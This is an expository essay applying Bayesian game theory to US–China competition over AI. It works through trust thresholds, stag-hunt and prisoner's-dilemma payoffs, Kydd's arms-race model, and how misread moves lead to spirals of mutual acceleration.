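# How rival great powers update their beliefs about each other in repeated competition over AI

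## The players, the game and what each side does not know

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government watches the other's progress as a matter of national security. Neither can directly observe what the other wants from the technology or how capable its best unreleased systems are. Each must infer this from the other's behaviour, such as its export rules, its spending and the limits it puts on its own laboratories. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has tools for this kind of inference. Scholars of international relations applied them to arms races and nuclear deterrence long before anyone applied them to AI.

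When Washington or Beijing speeds up its work on AI, the other has to judge why, and it can rarely tell from the move alone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) recounts two American moves. In July 2025 President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it. In December he announced that the chip designer Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China, with a 25% fee on the sales. A Chinese official could attribute the July speech to a wish to dominate or to a fear of falling behind China. The chip decision looks like a relaxation, but it could also be a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

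A government seeking supremacy and one afraid of its rival will often act the same way. If Beijing mistakes Washington's fear for ambition, it speeds up against a rival that would gladly have slowed down alongside it. If it mistakes ambition for fear, it holds back and Washington pulls ahead. Washington then reads either choice as evidence about Beijing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to once the idea of a race takes hold.

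### Types and beliefs

The standard way to analyse such a situation comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which starts from a regress of beliefs. In this case, Washington's best choice depends on what Beijing wants. It also depends on what Beijing believes Washington wants, because that belief will shape what Beijing does, and on what Beijing thinks Washington believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought any theory that tracked these beliefs level by level would be too cumbersome to use.

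His solution was to combine everything private about a player (its payoffs, its resources, its information about the other side) into a single label, the player's *type*. He then supposed that before play begins, a lottery draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that both players know. Each player sees only its own type. No such lottery took place for the United States and China, but it is a useful modeling device. With it, each player knows the rules of the game and is ignorant only of the other's draw, a chance event that ordinary game theory can handle.

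The result is a *Bayesian game*. An analyst defines one by specifying the players, their possible types, the actions open to them, the payoff from each combination of types and actions, and a *prior*, which is the probability each player gives to the other's types before it observes anything new. A strategy assigns an action to every type the player might be. The players' strategies form an equilibrium if no type of either player could do better by changing its action, given its beliefs and the other side's strategy.

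In a simple version of the AI contest, each government chooses either *restraint*, which means developing AI cautiously, or *acceleration*, which means going faster with less attention to risk. There are two types of government. A *security-seeking* government prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over its rival, while an *expansionist* government accelerates regardless of what its rival does. A government's *trust* is the probability it assigns to its rival being security-seeking. After seeing its rival's action, the government updates its trust from a *prior* to a *posterior* using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

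Uncertainty about capabilities fits the same scheme. Harsanyi gave the example of a battle in which one side does not know how many firearms the other has. An analyst can treat this as ignorance of how much damage an attack would do or of which attacks the enemy can mount, and Harsanyi showed that both can be modeled as ignorance about payoffs. Beijing's uncertainty about what an unreleased American model can do can therefore be treated in the same way as its uncertainty about what Washington intends to do with it.

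The assumption that both players start from a common prior fits the AI case poorly. In the simple two-type version, a prior that both players know implies that Washington knows exactly how much Beijing distrusted it at the outset. Two governments with separate intelligence services and very different memories of the past century have no obvious reason to start from the same probabilities. Harsanyi saw this problem and extended his theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent with one another, but most later models keep the common prior because it is much easier to work with.

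Governments also choose more than once. In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same choice each round, and each can base its action on the history, meaning what it has observed so far. If types persist, the posterior after one round becomes the prior for the next. Repetition therefore lets governments learn about each other. It also lets them punish each other, which is a separate mechanism. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) isolates learning by assuming that each player cares only about its payoff in the current round, so the prospect of later punishment does not affect its choice.

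### The payoffs and the trust threshold

The table gives the payoff to a security-seeking government in a single round.

| Own action | Rival shows restraint | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for a government. Getting ahead of a cautious rival has a smaller but still positive payoff, because the government takes on the extra risk of fast development. Mutual acceleration has a payoff of zero, and holding back while the rival accelerates is the worst outcome. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these payoffs, and the main conclusions depend on their order and relative size.

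Suppose a security-seeking government has trust t in its rival. Suppose also that a security-seeking rival would show restraint, while an expansionist one never does. Then:

- restraint pays t × 1 + (1 − t) × (−1) = 2t − 1;
- acceleration pays t × 0.5 + (1 − t) × 0 = 0.5t.

Restraint is at least as good when 2t − 1 ≥ 0.5t, which gives 1.5t ≥ 1, or t ≥ 2/3.

So a government can think its rival is probably peaceful and still be right to accelerate. At a trust of 0.6, restraint is worth 0.2 and acceleration 0.3. At 0.8, restraint is worth 0.6 and acceleration 0.4. The better choice changes at a trust of two thirds, so a modest change in belief around that point can reverse the policy.

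The trust threshold depends on the payoffs. If g is the reward from accelerating against a restrained rival and l is the loss from showing restraint alone, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's cutoff, rewritten in terms of trust, is t ≥ l / (1 + l − g). When g is 0.5 and l is 1, the required trust is two thirds. Raising g to 0.8 increases it to five sixths, while halving l to 0.5 with g still at 0.5 lowers it to one half. Anything that makes falling behind for a while less damaging therefore reduces the trust required.

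Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint. The derivation assumed that a security-seeking rival would hold back, but it will do so only if it trusts in turn. Let q be the probability that a security-seeking rival shows restraint. The condition becomes t × q ≥ 2/3. A government that is 90% sure of its rival's good aims, but only 70% sure that such a rival would hold back, gets 0.63, which is below 2/3, so it accelerates. This is Harsanyi's regress again, because Washington's trust in Beijing is no use unless Washington also believes that Beijing trusts Washington. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version with simultaneous moves, mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium, however high trust is, and below the threshold it is the only one.

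### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Two security-seeking governments with these payoffs are in a *stag hunt*. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined two hunters, each deciding whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They catch the stag only if both hunt it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the stag together, and each will do so if sure that the other will too. But a hunter who doubts the other may choose the hare instead.

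The *prisoner's dilemma* changes one number in the table, from 0.5 to 1.5, so that getting ahead of a restrained rival is better than mutual restraint. Acceleration is now the better reply to both restraint (1.5 against 1) and acceleration (0 against −1). The condition for restraint becomes 2t − 1 ≥ 1.5t, or t ≥ 2, which is impossible because t is a probability. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back does better by accelerating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give their "bad" type, the counterpart of an expansionist government, essentially these preferences. A security-seeking government is therefore unsure which of the two games' payoffs its rival has.

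Researchers disagree about which game the AI contest resembles. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for telling whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game like the stag hunt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. A is the payoff from building AGI first, B is the payoff from coming second, x is the chance that a cautious country still wins against an accelerating one, and c is the loss both countries bear from developing AGI riskily. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is less. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, the left side equals 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a stag hunt if c is 3.

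Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a compatible result for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant domain. When two states are nearly level and expect little enough harm from losing control of the technology, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm, there is a region called "Trust", where both states prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. They also find an asymmetric case, which a symmetric table cannot represent, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and finds that cooperation may become possible only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

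Babic and Wong argue firmly that the competition is a stag hunt, because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, although the model's owner can shut users out. This seems to be the wrong test. It describes the good the two countries produce, but the game depends on whether a government would rather lead alone or have both countries move cautiously. A government could have either preference even when models are free to download.

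In the formal models, much depends on how bad each government thinks an AI catastrophe would be, which complicates the idea of a type. Two governments might have the same ambitions, but one puts c at 1 and the other at 3. With the values above, the first accelerates whatever its rival does. Outsiders could not distinguish it from an expansionist government, yet a convincing safety study might change its behaviour. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one estimate of the risk, and they say a fuller model should include differing perceptions, among other things.

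Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repetition can sustain restraint, because each country can punish the other later. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat fails, because neither country has a reason to hold back in that round, and so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. The threat can work if the countries don't know when the game will end and value the future enough. The arrival of AGI would end the game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each round passes without AGI with probability p. The countries expect ten rounds in total at p = 0.9, but only two at p = 0.5. A country that thinks AGI is close therefore has less to fear from later punishment. The threat also requires each side to notice when the other has accelerated,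 and governments cannot count on that.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three things that ordinary speech runs together.

*Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's aims or capabilities. Beijing may know that an American laboratory has finished training a new model but not whether the model could penetrate Chinese military networks, or whether Washington would want to use it that way. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger of the years before AGI and will destabilise relations more than the technology itself. She even argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten the ambiguous period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes competitors cut corners on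 safety. In the payoff table's terms, Kreps is worried about t and Brundage about the cost of acceleration, so both could be right.

*Misperception* is an error in observing what a rival did. In autumn 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the announcement to argue that a one-sided American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It would be a misperception if an American official went further and recorded Alibaba's plan as a Chinese government decision to speed up AI development, when Beijing had ordered no such thing.

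*Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival saw or now believes. Washington approved the H200 sales but cannot tell whether Beijing saw them as restraint, commerce or a trap. If Beijing's next move is hostile, American officials will not know whether they are facing an expansionist government or a security-seeking one that misread the sales. Direct communication should reduce this uncertainty. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

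The three can occur separately. The one-shot game above has no earlier move to misread, and mistrust alone is enough to make both sides accelerate. Misperception does harm by adding to doubt that already exists, so a government that was completely certain of its rival's good aims would dismiss an alarming report as a mistake.

*Sino-US AI geopolitical game theory* (Vincendeau, May 2026), an essay for a political science blog, describes the AI contest between China and the United States as a Bayesian game in which neither government can see the other's inner workings and each updates its beliefs from the history of moves. Vincendeau argues that their mistrust arises from misinterpreting each other's behaviour, and recommends that Beijing bring its official position on autonomous weapons into line with its military's pursuit of AI-enabled command and control, that Washington accept legal checks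 on its own uses of AI, and that the two agree on limits neither may cross.

This description is plausible, and clearer positions might well help. But the essay specifies no types, priors or payoffs and derives no equilibrium, so its central claim about the cause of mistrust remains an assertion. The claim could be false if each government reads the other's behaviour correctly but is still unsure of its aims. It could also be false if one of them really is expansionist, in which case better observation would rightly lower trust. Vincendeau also calls the players' nature "the one known variable" and traces it to history and national ideology. But in Harsanyi's theory, a player does not know the rival's nature. If each side already knew it, neither would have anything left to learn about the other's aims from its moves.

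A game can be both Bayesian and a prisoner's dilemma, because the first term describes what the players know and the second describes what they want. The essay also presents the Bayesian game as the less pessimistic of the two, but two governments that update their beliefs correctly will still race if each would rather win than share restraint.

### When a state counts as one player

This analysis treats "Washington" and "Beijing" as single decision-makers, although private companies build most of the world's frontier AI. That simplification is harder to defend than including only two countries, which Roussel and colleagues justify by pointing out how heavily computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. Abraham and colleagues simply assume that governments guide their companies' choices, and they say a larger model should add private firms.

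*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons for still focusing on the American government. First, the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, and it has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, it may develop closer ties with those companies later. Third, rivals may believe the ties are close whether or not they are. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently took this achievement as a sign of American state power.

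Procurement and closer ties make the government a real player, at least for the moves it controls: export rules, military contracts, safety requirements, and decisions about whether to block a company's actions. The simplification is reasonable for those moves. It is weakest where a company acts for commercial reasons and the government neither ordered the act nor could easily have prevented it. The company's speed is then a poor indicator of the government's type, because a company could move quickly under either a security-seeking or an expansionist government.

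The AlphaGo case supports the single-player model only as an account of how the rival thinks. If Beijing attributes every American laboratory's work to Washington, a commercial product launch will lower Beijing's trust just as a government programme would. Washington knows it had no part in the launch, so it may not realise that Beijing has counted the launch as a move.

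## How one observed move changes a belief

How far an American product launch lowers Beijing's trust depends on how much Beijing trusted Washington beforehand. It also depends on how much likelier the launch was under an expansionist American government than under a security-seeking one. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds. A trust of 0.70 is the same as odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1, that the rival is security-seeking. Then:

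posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed move if the rival is security-seeking, divided by its probability if the rival is expansionist. A ratio above 1 raises trust, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### A computing programme and a concession

Suppose Washington's trust in Beijing is 0.70 when Beijing starts a huge state-backed computing programme. American analysts estimate that a security-seeking Chinese government would start one with probability 0.6, for economic reasons or from fear of falling behind, and that an expansionist government would do so with probability 0.9.

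- The prior odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.
- The posterior odds are 2.33 × 0.67 = 1.56.
- The new trust is 1.56 / (1 + 1.56) = 0.61.

The programme is weak evidence, and Washington still thinks Beijing is probably security-seeking. But trust has fallen below the two thirds that restraint requires under the payoff table, so Washington's better choice has changed from restraint to acceleration. This assumes that Washington learns of the programme before the next round and that a security-seeking Beijing would hold back in that round. From a trust of 0.70, any likelihood ratio below about 0.86 would have changed Washington's choice. Given the same evidence, a government that started with a trust of 0.90 would have ended with a trust of 0.86 and kept its policy.

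If Beijing had not started the programme, that would also have been evidence. The likelihood ratio for doing nothing is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which would have raised Washington's trust from 0.70 to 0.90. Before the event, Washington should expect the programme with probability 0.69 and no programme with probability 0.31. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 0.70, and it equals the prior whatever numbers are used. An official who predicts that anything China does next will lower American trust has therefore made a mistake, because if some observations would lower trust, at least one other must raise it.

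Now suppose Beijing makes a costly concession, such as opening its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. A security-seeking government would do this with probability 0.5 and an expansionist one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise from 1.56 to 15.6 and trust rises from 0.61 to about 0.94. The concession is strong evidence because an expansionist government would hardly ever make it, even though half of all security-seeking governments would also refuse.

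### Why the same act supports opposite conclusions

A move is evidence about a rival's aims only to the extent that the two types of rival would act differently. If both types of Chinese government would recruit AI engineers with probability 0.95, a recruitment drive should not change Washington's trust, even if the drive makes China much more capable. Washington might have good reason to worry about the new capability, but it would have no new reason to think that Beijing wants to use it aggressively.

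The probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 come from a theory of what each type of government would do, not from observation, and two governments can hold different theories. Suppose Britain and Japan both put the probability that Beijing is security-seeking at 0.60 when China releases its most capable model for anyone to download. British analysts believe that an expansionist government would keep such a model to itself. They think a security-seeking government would release it with probability 0.6 and an expansionist one with probability 0.2, so their estimate that Beijing is security-seeking rises to 0.82. Japanese analysts believe that an expansionist government would give the model away to make other countries dependent on it, while a security-seeking one would worry about misuse. They reverse the two release probabilities, and their estimate falls to 0.33.

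Both governments have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more data about the release itself would not settle their disagreement. An observer who thought the two theories equally likely would average the probabilities they give for the release, get 0.4 for both types, and learn nothing about China's aims.

The United States and China have interpreted the same moves over Taiwan differently. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, most Americans saw the visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a major escalation. When the Chinese defence minister said in 2022 that China would fight to the end if Taiwan seceded, the American side saw an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained that he had only reaffirmed the status quo. In both cases, the side that acted apparently thought a peaceful government would have done the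 same, and the other side disagreed.

Governments often reason about likelihoods without using the word. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states pay special attention to actions they believe a state content with the status quo would not take. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. In effect, he was saying that if Germany wanted only security, the probability that it would keep arming was close to zero.

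Chamberlain's inference was sound, but Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to go wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. If American officials do not see their own country as a threat, they will underestimate how likely a merely frightened Beijing would be to start a large computing programme. If they put that probability at 0.2 instead of the 0.6 used in the first example, the same programme lowers their trust from 0.70 to 0.34 rather than to 0.61.

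### Kydd's arms race

In a game-theoretic model, the analyst derives the probability of each type's actions, rather than guessing it, by assuming that each type chooses its best action given what it expects of the other side. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built such a model of an arms race in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Scholars had often blamed psychological bias when military build-ups led to growing suspicion and hostility. Kydd asked whether unbiased states would become more suspicious too.

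His game, which Arlt (2018), in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, sets out stage by stage, runs as follows:

1. Chance makes each state either security-seeking or "greedy", which is Kydd's term for a state that wants to overturn the status quo. Greedy states correspond roughly to expansionist governments.
2. Each state privately obtains a piece of intelligence about the other's type. It is right more often than wrong, and the other state does not know what it was. Good news makes a state *trusting* and bad news makes it *fearful*.
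3. Each state chooses whether to attack at once. If neither does, each chooses whether to build weapons, which cost money but improve its chances in a war.
4. Each state sees whether the other has built, then chooses whether to attack or defend. Striking first brings an advantage.

In one equilibrium, if the advantage of striking first is not too large, no state attacks at the start. All greedy states build. Fearful security-seeking states also build, because they think their rival is probably greedy. Only trusting security-seeking states refrain. In the last stage, greedy states attack, trusting security-seeking states never do, and fearful security-seeking states attack only if they saw the other side build. So when two fearful security-seeking states meet, each builds, sees the other build, and attacks, even though neither wanted war.

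An example with invented numbers shows why this needs no bias. Prior trust is still 0.70, and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. Good news multiplies the odds by 4 and raises trust to 0.90, while bad news divides them by 4 and lowers trust to 0.37. Suppose a security-seeking state has received bad news and then sees its rival build. A greedy rival would build for certain. A security-seeking rival would build only if it had also received bad news, which has a probability of 0.2 because the news would be false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2 / 1, and trust falls from 0.37 to 0.10.

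The observer knows that it is peaceful, so it reasons that a peaceful rival would probably have found this out and had no need to build. A greedy observer would be less suspicious, because it knows that a peaceful rival would have received bad news about it with probability 0.8, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.8. This difference arises even though every state in the model reasons perfectly.

The same equilibrium also allows suspicion to fall. Only trusting security-seeking states refrain from building, so a state that refrains has revealed its type.

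Kydd then asks when even a fearful security-seeking state can refrain from building weapons in order to reduce the other side's fear. He finds that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms racing and war, are especially likely to do so. This makes sense if more weapons would do little to save a weak state in a war, because it then gives up less by not building them. The gesture must still carry some military risk, because a greedy state would also make a concession that had no military value.

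If every security-seeking state refrains from building and greedy states still build, the likelihood ratio for building drops from 0.2 to zero, and a single build-up proves that a state is greedy. An analyst therefore cannot assign a move a fixed meaning, because its meaning depends on what the other types of state are doing at the time.

If these results carry over to AI, the country that is behind, or that finds the race more expensive, has the most reason to try holding back. They may not carry over fully, because Kydd's states build only once and may then go to war, whereas governments can accelerate AI development for years without anyone attacking. Arlt also contrasts the model with one that Kydd published in 2000, in which states bargain over something they can divide and an arms race never ends in war, even when one side is unsure of the other's strength. The claim that a build-up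 increases suspicion seems more reliable than the claim that suspicion leads to war.

Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, analyses a repeated version of a related game, in which states decide each period whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The threat of later punishment can then restrain even aggressive states. Their restraint looks just like that of a security-seeking government, so the likelihood ratio for restraint moves towards 1 and a rival learns less from observing it.

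### Bayesian realism and the views it answers

Kydd developed this approach in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* and named it *Bayesian realism*. Realism explains world politics by states' pursuit of security and power with no authority above them. *Offensive realists* such as John Mearsheimer argue that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, and that the resulting fear may keep even two security-seeking states from cooperating. *Defensive realists* such as Charles Glaser reply that two such states can cooperate without much difficulty if they recognise each other as security-seeking, and that uncertainty alone does not force them to compete.

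Acharya and Ramsay (2013) summarise the difference in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. Both of these schools treat states as always security-seeking, while Kydd lets aims differ between states and lets trust vary. Whether the United States should trust China then depends on its prior beliefs and on what China has done.

Offensive realists hold that states should plan for the worst case, which means acting as if trust were zero whatever the rival does. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, object that a rational state cannot ignore informative evidence, so worst-case planning does not follow from offensive realists' own assumption that states are rational. In the payoff table, at a trust of 0.94, restraint is worth 0.88 and acceleration 0.47, so a government that ignores the evidence and accelerates gives up 0.41.

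Offensive realists have a better argument based on the stakes. If the loss from being the only side to show restraint were 20 instead of 1, because the rival might gain a lasting hold over the country, the required trust would rise from about 0.67 to about 0.98. Trust of 0.94 would then be too low, so a government could update its beliefs perfectly and still behave as Mearsheimer expects. Much of the disagreement about AI may be about the size of this loss.

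Kydd also argues that wars and arms races between two security-seeking states are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. With the invented numbers for his 1997 model, both states are security-seeking with probability 0.49, and both of their intelligence services are then wrong with probability 0.04. The probability of a tragic war, one between two security-seeking states, is therefore about 0.02, while the probability of a war involving at least one greedy state is 0.51. Fewer than one war in twenty-five is tragic, or fewer than one in a hundred if each service is right 90% of the time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the general claim because it need not hold once states interact repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's moves.

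Acharya and Ramsay defend the pessimists in a different way. In their model, governments are slightly unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. For AI, this could be uncertainty about how much a country would gain by leading alone. Each government gets a slightly noisy reading. If the reading is low enough, the government is sure it faces a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates.

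Suppose that governments show restraint if their readings are high enough, and consider a government with the lowest reading at which any would. It thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival accelerates. So the probability it assigns to restraint by its rival is at most one half. With the payoffs in the table, restraint is worthwhile only if that probability is at least two thirds, so this government accelerates too. The same argument applies to each higher reading in turn, so nobody shows restraint in any equilibrium, even if both governments are sure that the game is a stag hunt and sure that the other is sure. In many versions of the game, letting them talk beforehand does not help.

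This result depends on the governments having only words with which to reassure each other, so, as Yoder and Haynes point out, it doesn't undermine Kydd's case for costly signals. They also tested that case by having people play a two-round version of his game in a laboratory. Cooperative first moves did build trust, and they worked best when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicts. But players cooperated much less often than his model implies, and low initial trust was a bigger obstacle. Offensive realism may therefore describe how people behave even if it doesn't describe how rational states would.

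### Chips, data centres and models as weak evidence

In Kydd's model, states build weapons, which are at least recognisable as weapons. The United States and China mostly compete over chips, data centres and models, which have both civilian and military uses.

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. According to Jervis, the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. He combines these two factors into four possible worlds.

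| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

When preparations for defense look different from preparations for attack, security-seeking states can identify each other by what they build. A line of forts with fixed guns can't be used to invade anyone, while mobile heavy artillery is particularly useful to a state planning an attack. Seeing which one a rival builds therefore gives a likelihood ratio far from 1.

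AI seems to belong in the top row. Jervis notes that building transport facilities alarms other states more if the facilities have no commercial value, since the builder can then want them only for military reasons. Most data centres have commercial value. If a security-seeking government would support a new one with probability 0.90 and an expansionist government with probability 0.95, the news should lower trust only from 0.70 to 0.69. A hardened underground facility with no paying customers would lower it to 0.32 if the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.5.

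Dual use also makes reassuring moves weaker evidence. If Chinese companies buy fewer advanced chips, Beijing may have chosen restraint, or demand for AI services may have fallen. If being first in AI brings a large enough advantage, even a security-seeking government will want the most dangerous systems, for the same reason that Jervis expects peaceful states to buy offensive weapons when defence is too expensive.

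Even measures that look purely defensive leave room for doubt about intent. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Jervis points out that aggressors need protection too, and that Hitler built a line of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once France could no longer enter German territory, the countries of Central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies. A government that had secured its own networks might likewise feel freer to attack others.

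Where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive preparations look alike, Jervis thinks a state's level of arms spending is still important evidence of its aims, though a heavy spender may only be frightened. This evidence is also hard to use with AI. To call China's computing capacity excessive, an American analyst would need to know how much a country with purely commercial aims would build, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

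When likelihood ratios are this close to 1, the analyst's theory also largely determines whether a move raises or lowers trust. One adviser thinks a trustworthy rival would build a new data centre with probability 0.90 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.95, while another adviser reverses the two numbers. Their estimates differ by only 0.05, but if their government's trust stands at 0.67, it falls below the threshold for restraint under the first adviser's estimates and stays above it under the second's.

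## Learning over many rounds when moves are misread

A government that misreads a rival's move will usually see more moves, which can correct the mistake. Later rounds can also entrench it, because the government acts on its mistaken belief and the rival then has to interpret that action. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze both outcomes in a repeated version of the security dilemma.

In each round, one government moves first. The other receives a report of that move, which may be wrong, and then makes its own move. The two swap roles every round, their types never change, and each cares only about its payoff in the current round. A government mistakes its rival's restraint for acceleration with probability π, but it never mistakes acceleration for restraint. Since an expansionist government never shows restraint, a single report of restraint proves that the rival is security-seeking.

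Nobody has a good estimate of π. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that it is higher between groups with little shared history or culture, and where moves are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. Both conditions seem to apply to the United States and China. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, point out that the mathematics is the same if the error comes from the acting side instead, because a peaceful group contains a fraction π of extremists who act aggressively on their own. An American laboratory that raced ahead against Washington's wishes would be an example if Beijing took its behaviour for government policy.

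### What a sighting of acceleration is worth

Suppose Beijing starts out believing there is a 0.10 probability that Washington is expansionist, so its trust is 0.90. It then sees Washington accelerate. Beijing would certainly see this if Washington were expansionist, but would see it only through an error if Washington were security-seeking, so the likelihood ratio is π.

If π is 0.1, the odds that Washington is security-seeking fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, and the probability that it is expansionist rises to 0.53. If π is 0.3, the odds fall only to 2.7:1, and the probability rises to 0.27. A second sighting raises it to 0.55. The table gives the probability that Washington is expansionist after one, two and three sightings.

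| Chance of misreading restraint | One sighting | Two sightings | Three sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The better a government's intelligence is, the more seriously it should take an alarming report. With the payoffs used so far, restraint is no longer worthwhile once the probability that the rival is expansionist passes one third. One report is enough to make Beijing accelerate if the error rate is 10%, but at 30% it should hold back despite the first report. Accidental retaliation is therefore most likely at an intermediate error rate, about 22% with these numbers, where errors are common but Beijing still believes each report enough to act on it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with the general point that signals of intermediate quality are the worst.

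The second and third columns depend on two assumptions. One is that errors in different rounds are independent. If American satellites misclassify a certain kind of Chinese data centre, they will probably do so again next year, so the second report adds little to the first. An analyst who treats the two reports as separate evidence will become far too sure of China's hostility.

The other assumption is that a security-seeking rival keeps showing restraint throughout. This is doubtful, because the rival is also watching the other side's moves and may have become afraid.

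### When an alarmed rival accelerates too

Once a security-seeking Washington is alarmed, it is as certain to accelerate as an expansionist one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 1 = 1. Further sightings of acceleration should then leave Beijing's trust unchanged, even if they continue for ten years. If Beijing overlooks this and keeps multiplying the odds by 0.1, it will be 99% sure after three sightings that Washington is expansionist, when the evidence may support only 53%.

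A single error can leave two security-seeking governments stuck in this way. If they take turns, the government that moves first in a round needs somewhat less trust than two thirds to show restraint, because its rival would see it accelerate and do the same, leaving it no chance of getting ahead. With trust t, restraint is at least as good as acceleration when (1 − π)(2t − 1) − π ≥ 0, so the required trust is 0.53 if π is 0.05 and 0.56 if π is 0.10. If π is above 0.25, restraint requires more trust when the governments take turns than when they move at the same time, because the first government has too much reason to fear that its rival will misread it.

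Suppose π is 0.05 and both governments begin with a trust of 0.90.

1. Washington shows restraint. Beijing sees acceleration, its trust falls to 0.31, and it accelerates in response.
2. Beijing now moves first and accelerates. Washington does not know that Beijing misread its first move. It reasons that a security-seeking Beijing could have produced this sighting in two ways: by misreading Washington in round 1 (probability 0.05), or by showing restraint that Washington has just misread (0.95 × 0.05). Together these come to about 0.10, so Washington's trust falls to 0.47.
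3. Washington needs a trust of 0.53 to show restraint, so it accelerates. Beijing knows that either type of Washington would do this after round 2, and its trust stays at 0.31.
4. Beijing accelerates again. Washington's trust falls to 0.32, because a security-seeking Beijing that had correctly seen Washington's original restraint would by now have tried restraint itself.

From then on, each government's trust stays at about 0.31 and both accelerate in every round. A *spiral* is a long run of mutual acceleration that starts from one misread move, and a *trap* is a spiral that never ends. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when errors are rare enough, misreading the first move always leads to a trap.

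The first move matters so much because neither government yet has proof of the other's type. If Beijing reads Washington's first move correctly, it knows for certain that Washington is security-seeking. Beijing will then keep offering restraint until Washington recognizes it, even if Washington misreads one of Beijing's moves along the way. Two security-seeking governments therefore fall into a trap only when the first move is misread, which has a probability of 5% at an error rate of 5%.

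At an error rate of 10%, the same first mistake is less damaging. Washington makes more allowance for error, so its trust after round 2 is 0.63, above the 0.56 it needs. It tries restraint again in round 3, and Beijing has a 90% chance of seeing this correctly. A trap now requires Beijing to misread Washington's first two opening moves, which has a probability of 1%. The higher error rate therefore produces more false alarms but fewer traps. With these payoffs and priors, a single error is enough to cause a trap only if the error rate is below about 6.6%.

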